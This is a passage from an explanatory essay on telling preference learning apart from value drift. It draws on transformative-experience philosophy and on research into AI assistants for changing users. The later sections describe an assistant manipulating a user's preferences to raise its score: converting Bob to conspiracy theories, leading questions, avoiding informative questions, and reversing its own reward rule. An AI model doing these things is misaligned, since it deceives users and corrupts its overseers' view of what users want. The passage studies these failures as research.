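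| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The models that started out Republican almost never followed the prompt, but most readily returned to Republican answers when the researchers weakened their later training. A test of current opinions would have missed this difference. The response to the prompt is harder to interpret than the response to weakened training, because a model that ignores the prompt may hold its view firmly or may just be worse at following instructions.

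Training meant to improve skill can also change values. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to tasks such as mathematics problems, the small models also moved towards the larger model's political leanings. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training models to be helpful weakened the compassion for animals that earlier training had given them, while training them to write code preserved it.

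Comparisons between generations of models are harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that measured values became more tightly clustered from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But GPT-2 was poor at answering questions of any kind, so some of the scatter in its results probably reflects low competence rather than its values.

### What a reward for a language model assumes

Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average probabilities of supporting, opposing and staying neutral. These probabilities describe the model's policy. Post-training can change both the model's knowledge and how it turns goals into answers, so an analyst must assume that both stayed the same to infer a change in reward from a change in these probabilities.

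Inverse reinforcement learning needs further assumptions. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent maximises a reward, everything relevant is observable, and its behaviour carries over perfectly to new environments that the observer designs. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing on some of their agent's grids. The agent reached the goal 98.9 per cent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. An analyst could model this behaviour by assigning a small reward to keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect instead that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it might ignore an equally useless object with a different name, and a reward for picking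 up objects would predict its behaviour badly.

Whether an agent has drifted also depends on whose instructions define its assigned goal. Menon and colleagues used the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions from whoever sets up the agent, to tell models to pursue profit. They then asked for low emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. By the drift score, the Gemini models had abandoned their goal, but a model that had always prioritized the latest request would have made the same trades.

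## Experiences that teach and experiences that change the person

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes two effects an experience can have. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having an experience of that kind. It is *personally transformative* if it changes something fundamental about her, such as her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Becoming a mother can have both effects. Only the mother can compare her life before and after the birth, and by then the experience has already affected her. Researchers can restart an AI agent from a point before its behaviour changed, but nobody can return her to the time before the birth.

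An epistemic transformation can be taste discovery, while a personal transformation that changes someone's core preferences is reward drift. Many of the experiences that interest Paul transform a person in both ways.

### Durian, vampires and parenthood

Durian is a pungent fruit that people tend to either love or hate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, following Paul, uses it as an example of something that other people's descriptions can't convey. Someone who has never eaten durian doesn't know what it tastes like or whether she will love it. After one bite she knows both, and she still cares about the same things as before. If she then buys durian every week, the natural explanation is that she has learned she likes it.

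In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a one-time offer to join a race of modern vampires who drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Vampires have senses that humans lack, and the person considering the offer can't imagine what those are like. All her friends and relatives have already accepted, and they tell her it is the best thing that ever happened to them. But she can't tell from their enthusiasm whether they have discovered something that she would value too or have acquired the tastes of vampires, because they would be equally enthusiastic in either case.

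Parenthood is Paul's main real-life example. A new parent learns what it is like to hold her own child, and may also come to want different things. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes parents who still like their friends as much as before but now value time with their child more. Paul accepts that having a child doesn't change everyone in this way. When it does, the learning and the change happen over the same few months, so even the parent may not know which explains a particular choice.

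### Paul's argument against the ordinary way of choosing

People often decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues that nobody can rationally decide in this way. Her argument has four premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person must give each possible outcome at least a rough value, then pick the option with the highest expected value.
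2. When people choose in the ordinary way, the value of having a child depends mainly on what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what a new kind of experience is like, or how much she would value it, before she has had an experience of that kind.
4. Having a first child is a new kind of experience.

So a prospective parent has no rational way to value having a child, and can't compare it with remaining childless. The argument applies equally to someone who decides against children because she imagines she would dislike being a parent. Paul doesn't think either choice is wrong, and she allows that people can rationally choose on some other basis, as farmers once did when they needed more workers.

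The third premise draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Paul adds that until then Mary can't know whether she will find red delightful or terrifying, or how strong the feeling will be.

Cautious decision rules don't solve the problem. A visitor to Australia choosing between marmalade and Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, might decide to avoid the worst possible outcome. But to do that, she needs to know how bad Vegemite would be if she disliked it. If she knows only that she might find it disgusting, she can't tell whether the taste would be mildly unpleasant or ruin her morning.

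Some critics say the first premise misdescribes decision theory. Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, that Paul treats utilities as real mental states that people must consult when they deliberate. On a more standard view, a person needs only consistent preferences, and having a child is simply a choice made under great uncertainty. Other critics reject the second premise, because people also have children for reasons that don't depend on how parenthood feels. Paul replies that the feeling might be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else.

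The fourth premise is also open to doubt. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. This answer protects the argument, but it means parenthood may teach some people much less than the premise suggests. Finding out how many would require asking what they have done before.

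### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own proposal is that a person deciding whether to have a child can ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, instead of asking whether she would enjoy it. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of *revelation*. The person can rationally have a child without predicting whether she will be happy, as long as she wants to make the discovery, and can rationally decline if she doesn't.

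This works well for durian, because the discovery requires little sacrifice and a bad taste soon passes. It works less well when the outcome could be terrible. If the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, as Paul says, it can also outweigh the value of finding out. Villiger adds that if the value of revelation comes from how the discovery feels, nobody can know it in advance. If it comes from something else, such as having a wider range of experiences, Paul's argument gives no reason to let it decide the choice when other values that don't depend on how an experience feels can't.

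Revelation also can't guide a choice between becoming a parent and becoming a vampire, since both would reveal something new. And a person who has a child mainly to find out what it is like does not seem to count the child among her reasons.

### What other people's reports can tell

A prospective parent can ask people who already have children what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa compare this to a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It would be reasonable to look, even though nobody who hasn't looked could imagine what is there.

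Parents' reports differ, so Pettigrew treats the unknown utility as one more uncertain fact. Suppose 10 per cent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. A person who thinks these figures apply to her can calculate an expected utility of

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If remaining childless is worth 0 to her, she should do that. She doesn't have to know what being a parent is like, only how much she is likely to value it.

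Paul objects that relying on statistics makes the choice inauthentic. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but has one because statistics indicate that it will make her happier. Anne seems to have ignored her own point of view. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about Anne's own utilities, so she isn't deferring to other people about what to care about, as she would be if she adopted a moral opinion because most people held it.

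Another difficulty, according to Sarah Moss, is that the person may not know which statistics apply to her. Suppose that among adoptive parents the figures are 10, 70 and 20 per cent. Someone who plans to adopt would then expect a utility of +0.7 instead of −0.8, and should make the opposite choice. Moss concludes that a person who can't rule out such differences lacks the knowledge a rational decision requires. This is a high standard, since people must often act on the best figures they can find.

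Some evidence also suggests that people predict their own feelings better than Paul's argument implies. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no less accurately than their feelings about familiar ones. But a correct prediction that one will be happy as a parent doesn't show whether that happiness would satisfy the values one has now or those one would have as a parent.

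The same ambiguity affects parents' reports. Suppose a parent says that parenthood is worth 10 to her. If her values stayed the same and she discovered how much she enjoys parenthood, her report is evidence of what someone with similar values would discover. If her values changed, parenthood might still be worth −12 by her old ones. In that case, a prospective parent who shares those old values learns that she might become someone who loves being a parent, but not that she has reason to want that. Pettigrew therefore needs a separate answer for utilities that change.

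### Giving several selves a say

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self receives a weight, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected value according to the weighted average of the selves' utilities.

In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for her local council. She currently values following rules slightly more than directing her own work. Conservation would suit her fairly well and wouldn't change her. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her now.

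Suppose conservation is worth 6 to her, by her values now and later. Police work is worth 2 by her present values and 7 by the values she would acquire. If her present self has weight w and her future self has the rest, police work is worth

2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 5w

This is more than 6 only if w is below 0.2. If Aneri gives her present values even a quarter of the weight, she should take the conservation job.

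The weights matter because values, unlike beliefs, can conflict without anyone being mistaken. Pettigrew notes that nobody wonders whether to give weight to her past beliefs, since her present beliefs already include whatever she learned from them. His character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If she has learned that music would never have satisfied her, her old enthusiasm was a poor estimate of something she now knows better, and it deserves no weight. If her values have changed, her past self wanted something different, and it is an open question whether that should still count. An adviser must decide which of these happened before setting the weights properly.

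Utilities are also hard to compare between selves. In standard theory, doubling all of a person's utilities leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. But if Aneri doubles only the scale of the police officer she might become, police work is worth 14 to that self and is the better choice whenever w is below two-thirds. Pettigrew proposes ways to match the scales, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their success as an open question. Paul objected in 2022 that the approach treats a person's future selves like other people, when the person wants to know how to live a single life that includes them.

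### Whether people valued it all along

If every apparent change of values were really a discovery, there would be no need to distinguish learning from value change. Economists can treat tastes as fixed by convention, but a philosopher who says that a new parent valued family all along is making a claim about what the parent was like before having a child.

Some cases fit this description easily. Pettigrew imagines someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. He values the pleasure of eating on both days, and only the source of that pleasure changes. Pettigrew's brother refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because he hated the unpleasant taste, which he would no longer experience if he learned to like broccoli.

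It is harder to say what Aneri would value throughout her years in the police. The most natural answer is that she always values getting whatever she approves of at the time. But then the theory implies that she should become a police officer even if the gain is slight and the change in her is large, which gives her present values no special protection. It also has a strange implication for Chinara, who will long to have finished a novel the whole time she is writing it, but will stop caring once it is done. She would never have what she wants when she wants it, so the theory implies that she should not start, though Pettigrew thinks it would be perfectly rational for her to write the book.

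One could instead say that people learn what is objectively valuable, as some new parents do when they say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. On this view, a person's utilities are her best estimates of the true ones. Effie, for example, is 20 and might join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is truly worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one answer or the other, and will value it at either 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these equally likely, so the value she expects to assign at 30 is 5, the same as now. Her estimates therefore form a martingale, as a learner's should.

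Fernando could sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, which he now thinks best, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. If he expected to discover that his children have the better claim, he should already believe it. He still favors the charity, so he is not predicting a discovery. His situation is more like that of someone who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms and knows that he will soon believe he is floating in outer space. Being able to predict that belief gives the person no reason to adopt it now.

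Not every predictable change is irrational, though. Fernando's partner, Franklin, favours health charities over educational ones and knows that his preference will reverse as he ages. He considers both opinions reasonable and doesn't expect his later self to be better informed. Calling this learning assumes that there is a correct ranking of good causes and a correct answer to how much better one is than another. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others, but finds it implausible that there are facts this detailed.

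One can still redescribe any change as a discovery by including the person's new condition in her old values. Someone who becomes a vampire and loves blood could say that she had always valued whatever would please her in a vampire's body. An analyst could describe the rats that suddenly wanted salt similarly. But someone brainwashed by a cult could equally say that she had always valued obedience for anyone with her present brain. If the redescription covers her too, it doesn't distinguish learning from other changes.

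### Working towards a value

Agnes Callard describes *aspiration* as a process in which a person works to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. This differs from both simple discovery and change that merely happens to a person. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur, for example, can't yet taste most of what she hopes to appreciate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard says that such a person acts on *proleptic* reasons, which are provisional reasons directed at a good she understands only vaguely and indirectly.

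This explains something that revelation leaves out. The wine student doesn't want just any new experience, and would be disappointed if the course taught her to love cigars. Her vague idea of good wine guides what she practises and whose advice she takes. If a famous Burgundy tastes dull to her, she may blame her palate and try again, while someone who is only finding out what she likes could reasonably conclude that she doesn't like Burgundy.

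Aspiration therefore involves both kinds of transformation. The student learns to notice flavours that were always in the glass, and she also comes to care about them. Callard thinks becoming a parent can also be part of a long process, since people often spend years thinking and learning about it before they try to have a child.

Many changes don't begin with an aim, however. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that people are open to transformation because they are vulnerable and dependent, and that transformation is often gradual. Someone whose priorities shift during a long illness may never have aspired to her new values. Aspiration also doesn't guarantee that the new value is worth having. A cult recruit may start with a vague sense of something good and work hard to understand it. Callard's account can explain why it was rational for the recruit to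 begin, but her later satisfaction doesn't show that she was right.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

In the New Testament, Saul persecutes the followers of Jesus until a vision on the road to Damascus turns him into one of them. He would once have said such a convert had been deceived, but after the vision he thought he had previously failed to see the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as more than a change of belief because it altered his whole way of life.

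Saul's conversion is weak evidence that his fundamental values changed. He had wanted to serve God all along, and if he came to believe that God had sent Jesus, the same wish would require him to live entirely differently. His new preferences could derive from that wish and his new belief, just as a preference for a particular lottery ticket can derive from wanting money and believing that the ticket will win. If so, he would disagree with his earlier self mainly about whether God had sent Jesus.

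Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian is harder to explain this way. The Russian is a socialist who will inherit a fortune, and he fears that wealth will destroy his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. Suppose that at fifty he keeps the money and calls his old ideals naive. He can say that he lacked experience when he was young, but his younger self predicted he would think this and blamed the corrupting effect of money. Each can explain why the other is wrong, so neither one's confidence shows who is right.

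His wife could ask what he has learned. If he says he saw several communes fail, and knowing about those failures would have changed his mind at twenty-five, then learning explains at least part of the change. If he knew all this at twenty-five and remained a socialist, drift is more likely. He also foresaw the direction of the change, which counts against learning for the same reason it did with Fernando.

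### Whose endorsement counts

The earlier self's approval does not reliably show whether a change was a discovery or the loss of something the person valued, even though the earlier self's values are the ones at risk. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang, a serious man, wants to become a little more frivolous and plans to spend time with a friend who will influence him. He approves of the change beforehand, but it is still drift in what he values. Pettigrew's brother, by contrast, would have rejected a liking for broccoli, although he would have lost nothing he cared about by acquiring it.

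After a choice changes someone, she knows more, but she may approve of the choice only because she has changed. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she conceives now, she will love the child and won't wish she had a different one. Her later approval will be sincere, but it is a poor reason to conceive now. In other cases, the person will regret whatever she chooses. Cheragh is planning a novel that would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

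A *higher-order* preference, meaning a preference about what to prefer, often changes along with the preference it concerns, so it is often no more stable as a guide. The young Russian wants to remain a socialist, and if he stops being one he will probably stop wanting to be one. Some higher-order preferences do last. Someone who doesn't want children may wish that she did, and may keep that wish whatever she decides.

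Even if a person's higher-order preferences never change, we can't use them to identify learning. Imagine someone who watches reality television and has always wished that she preferred Handel. She could spend a year learning to hear how the voices in a chorus fit together, or she could take a drug that makes any recording of Handel pleasant. Either result would satisfy her wish, but only the year of listening would teach her anything about the music. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the wish should have more authority than the preference, since the viewer might do better to get over her snobbery and enjoy her programmes.

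We could also ask what the earlier self would think if she knew everything relevant. This gives the right answer for durian, because someone who has had one bite knows what it tastes like and still has her old values to judge it by. But a person can't know what it is like to be a vampire until she is one, and by then she may judge it by a vampire's values. When a change is less drastic, she can try part of it first. Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that couples live together before they marry, so that a big decision is less abrupt and easier to reverse. Living together also lets them learn a good deal about marriage before the experience has had much time to change them.

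## What an assistant should do when it cannot tell

In March, Nadia's piano assistant has to start choosing her pieces, whether or not it knows why she gave up hard studies. It can spend the spring teaching her to play those studies, or accept that she has a new goal and find easy pieces for her to enjoy.

Suppose the teaching is worth 10 to her if she still wants to master difficult music. If she doesn't, it is worth −4, because she would spend her evenings on lessons she no longer cares about. Switching goals is worth 2 if she still wants the old one and 6 if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she still wants it, the expected values are

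teaching: 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

switching: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

Teaching and switching are worth the same when p, the probability that she still wants the old goal, is 10/18, or about 0.56. At even odds, teaching is worth 3 and switching 4, so the assistant should switch. It should also switch if p is 0.52, even though she probably still wants the old goal, because teaching someone who has lost interest is the worse mistake.

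### Paying for an answer

The assistant could first ask whether she would play a hard study tonight if she were certain it would go well. If her answer is always right, then at even odds asking leads to teaching worth 10 half the time and switching worth 6 the other half, an average of 8. If we subtract 1 for the time the question takes her, asking is worth 7, compared with 4 for switching without asking.

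If the assistant is already fairly sure, the answer will seldom change what it does. Even a perfect answer is worth getting only when p is between 0.125 and 0.9.

Nadia may also misjudge what she would enjoy. If her answer is right with probability q, whichever explanation is true, and the assistant acts on it, the expected value at even odds is

0.5 × [10q + 2(1 − q)] + 0.5 × [6q − 4(1 − q)] − 1 = 9q − 2

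When answers are right 75 per cent of the time, asking is worth 4.75, only slightly more than switching straight away. The assistant does better not to ask if answers are right less than two-thirds of the time.

The value of asking also depends on which people give wrong answers. Suppose that people whose goals have changed always say so, but half of those who still want the old goal say they no longer do. The answers are right 75 per cent of the time overall, and asking is worth 5. If instead half of those whose goals have changed claim to want the old one, perhaps to please their teacher, asking is worth only 4.5.

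### How to use the old log

If Nadia has been learning, her September choices are still evidence of what she values, as long as the assistant accounts for what she believed when she made them. Chan and colleagues simulated what happens without this correction. They had a program estimate the payouts of four slot machines from a player's first five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner they tried, a program that assumed the player already knew the payouts made a worse estimate than it had before seeing any choices.

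If Nadia's reward has drifted, her September choices reflect a reward she no longer has, though they may still show how quickly she learns a new piece. The assistant can also use them to decide what to offer if her choices change again, since people sometimes return to old interests.

While the assistant is unsure, it should keep both interpretations. If it stored only the average value of each option, 3 for teaching and 4 for switching, it would still make the right choice today, but it would lose track of its uncertainty and so have no reason to ask her anything.

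### Feedback after the assistant has acted

Another weakness of asking questions in advance is that an assistant does so only when it is unsure. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is confident when a user's preferences switch and never learns from feedback after acting, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If it instead updates after the first mistake following each switch, it makes at most one mistake per switch.

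In the proof, the correct option changes once, and the change is equally likely to come at any of, say, 100 tasks. Nothing the agent sees depends on when the change happens, so its actions can't depend on that either. The best it can do is keep to the old option for the first half and then switch, which leads to about 25 mistakes on average, compared with one if it gets feedback.

The result assumes that feedback is truthful, noise-free and detailed enough to identify the right action. It also assumes that a confident agent never asks questions. An agent that asked about every tenth task, however confident it was, would notice the switch too, although its user would answer many unnecessary questions.

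Liang and colleagues tested the idea with language models playing both the agent and most of the users' part. Forty simulated users gave a robot household tasks such as fetching a drink, and twenty others asked an agent to shop for them. The agents learned each user's preferences and took a test, then went through the same training tasks with changed preferences and took a second test. The table gives the percentage of test tasks they got right:

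| Agent | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked beforehand did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It was confident in the notes it had stored about each user, so it rarely asked again. The difference was smaller in the shopping tasks, but corrections helped there too.

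An agent learns from a correction that its choice was wrong, but it may not learn why. One simulated user, Alex, believes that rest cures fatigue and so drinks herbal tea when drowsy. Alex then changes to favour stimulation and wants an energy drink instead. Liang and colleagues count this as preference drift, but Alex may have wanted to feel better all along and only changed beliefs about what works. The robot should bring the energy drink either way, but if the new belief is false, it could also help by telling Alex so.

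### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit models a person whose reward stays fixed while she discovers it. In each round, she suggests a slot machine, and the assistant plays that machine or another one. Only she sees the payout, so the assistant has to infer what she likes from what she suggests next.

If she already knew the payouts and only made occasional errors, the assistant could play whichever machine she suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose Nadia's first jazz piece happens to go badly, so she asks for classical music from then on. An assistant that follows her most frequent request will never give her jazz again, and she'll never find out that she would have liked it.

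A better assistant tries every machine from time to time, whatever she suggests, but less and less often. The rest of the time, it plays the machine she has suggested most often. If she usually suggests the machine with the best average so far, the share of rounds it spends on worse machines shrinks towards zero.

A person who learns poorly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. Suppose someone playing slot machines stays with a machine after it pays and switches after it doesn't. She would never settle on the best machine by herself, but each choice she suggests to an assistant shows whether the last round paid. When each round either pays or doesn't, the assistant can use her suggestions to do as well as the best possible player who sees the payouts directly.

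In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues trained assistants for several kinds of learner. One learner usually chose the machine with the best record and sometimes chose at random. She gained 2.1 points on average with an assistant trained to help her, but lost 4.0 with one that assumed she already knew the payouts. She also lost up to 2.2 points with an assistant trained for another kind of learner, so knowing that someone is learning isn't enough for an assistant to help her.

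In a version where the assistant can either act itself or let the person act, it learned to try every machine for her, then watch what she chose, then keep to the machine she seemed to prefer. Nadia's assistant could likewise give her a few pieces of each kind, let her choose freely for a week, and then follow her choices.

Such exploration is safe in the model because playing a machine never changes its payout. But all the players were simulated, and real people can come to like music by hearing it. If the assistant chooses jazz for a month, it might create the preference that it then observes.

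### When the assistant can change the reward

Carroll and colleagues analyse this possibility with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states and one reward function. Theirs adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which the assistant's actions can change:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads from external state s and cognitive state θ to new states s′ and θ′. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can be used to evaluate any action, including one the assistant took when the person was in a different cognitive state.

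In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original state. Each round has these rewards:

| | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original reward | 10 | −100 |
| By his reward as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

By Bob's original reward, leaving him alone for three rounds scores 30, and showing him conspiracy theories scores −300. If we instead score each round by the reward he has at the time, showing him the theories scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the next two. That total of 100 is higher than 30, so an assistant that maximises satisfaction as it occurs will convert him.

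Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the assistant should maximise:

| Notion | Which reward judges the assistant | What the assistant does with Bob | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's reward at each moment | Converts him, given at least three rounds | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The reward they end up with | Converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
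| Initial reward | The reward they start with | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | It can lock in early values |
| Natural shifts | The rewards they would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | It can't aim for better values than those, and may still cause unwanted change |
| Constrained real-time reward | The reward at each moment, but the assistant must not alter how it develops | Leaves him alone | It rules out even welcome influence |
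| Myopic reward | The current reward, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one | It allows influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One reward that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which reward is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every reward the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Any one of these rewards can block help |

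Under the last notion, the assistant may act only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under each of those rewards. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better under one reward without becoming worse under another. This protects Bob, but it also lets the conspiracy theorist he might become veto any attempt to make him better informed.

An assistant that judges by a person's initial reward can still have a reason to change that person, as an example adapted from Derek Parfit shows. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The natural-shifts notion leads to the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

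Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't reliably help. An assistant that maximizes real-time reward doesn't influence Bob if it plans over only one or two rounds. But an assistant that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which users enjoy now but which makes them trust its recommendations less later.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her, even on days when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. A rule that separates the cases would have to take into account how each change comes about, for example whether it depends on false information.

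These examples show that each notion can fail even when the assistant knows all the relevant rewards and how they change. The examples are simple and their numbers are invented, so they don't indicate how often real assistants would go wrong. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose wishes count.

### Counting influence as help

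An assistant that assumes people only ever learn will tend to judge its work by their final reward. On that assumption, Bob's early objection was a mistake he has since corrected, and his latest opinion is the best evidence of what he always wanted. The assistant will therefore rescore the first round from −100 to 100 and record 300 points of help over three rounds, which the original Bob would have rated at −300. By this measure, converting him is worthwhile even if there is only one round.

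The same could happen to Nadia. Suppose she still wants to master difficult music, but the assistant teaches so badly that its lessons are worth only 5 to her. Easy pieces are worth 2 by her present values, but they will be worth 6 by her new ones if the assistant first talks her out of caring about difficulty. An assistant that records this change as a discovery will conclude that it raised her score from 5 to 6 by helping her find out what she likes. She may sincerely agree, but the change itself can produce later approval, as it can with parents and converts.

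It would also be wrong for the assistant to treat every change that follows its actions as manipulation, because teaching changes what people choose too. If the assistant explains why Nadia's studies kept failing and she goes back to them, it has influenced her by giving her accurate information. Carroll and colleagues suggest one could judge each action by how the person would rate it if her beliefs were correct. This would stop an assistant from gaining by deceiving her, but the assistant would first have to separate her beliefs from her wants, which it can't yet do.

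The assistant can at least keep a record of what it said and offered before each change. It could also compare a student with similar students who received different treatment, as in the experiments that estimate how recommenders shift their users' preferences.

### Reward learning that the assistant can't steer

An assistant can also distort its own conclusions about what someone wants. In the March decision, acting correctly is worth 10 if Nadia still wants the old goal but only 6 if she doesn't. Suppose the two are equally likely, the assistant scores itself by whatever she tells it, and a leading question will always get her to say that she still loves a challenge. An honest question would give it an average score of 8, and the leading one gives it 10. After the leading question, it teaches her whether or not she still wants the old goal, and the true average value of doing that is 3.

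Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study when a learner can do this. They define two conditions:

- A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it will end up with.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent learns but can't alter. This is the stronger condition.

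In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. Being a banker earns more reward. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking a parent. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of parent can still change the result.

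An unriggable process makes the expected reward function a martingale, like the estimates of someone learning about a fixed taste, but it doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half in either case, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

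Armstrong and colleagues also simulated a robot that had to ask a parent which goal was correct. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the robot avoided asking. It remained formally undecided and pursued the banker's money, scoring 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct reward.

Their remedy is to define the correct reward by what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy, such as going straight to the mother. The robot then gains nothing by avoiding her or asking someone else. For Nadia, the equivalent might be what she would have said in June if she had never used the assistant. But nobody can observe that answer, and it leaves out anything she learns from good lessons.

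Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the results on changing preferences. Nadia needs to be able to correct the assistant after it acts, but an assistant that can influence her corrections can also steer what it learns from them.

### Which changes to permit

An assistant can hardly avoid influencing people, so some researchers try to specify which influence is acceptable. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They would consult people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences, and their *preference-change preferences*, which are about how their preferences form. Nadia might be glad if learning to play easy pieces expressively led her to love them,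 but object if the assistant caused the same change by hiding her progress on hard ones.

Several proposals judge influence by its method. On one view that Franklin and colleagues discuss, subliminal influence is objectionable because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable. Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Another proposal allows an influencer to guide people towards their existing goals but not to change those goals.

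Each rule has awkward cases. People often come to like music by hearing it, without reflecting on it or knowing why, and few would call this manipulation. A ban on changing goals would stop a teacher from trying to get a bored student to love music. The ban also requires the assistant to know whether Nadia's wish for difficulty is fundamental or comes from, say, a belief that her friends admire it.

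Another approach is to respect the preferences people would have if they were calm and fully informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and would not want an assistant to replace those preferences with what they would conclude after calm reflection.

People could instead tell an assistant in advance how to handle later changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing is what she asked for if she is only hungry and tired of salad, but it no longer serves the purpose of her instruction if her doctor has since told her the diet is unnecessary.
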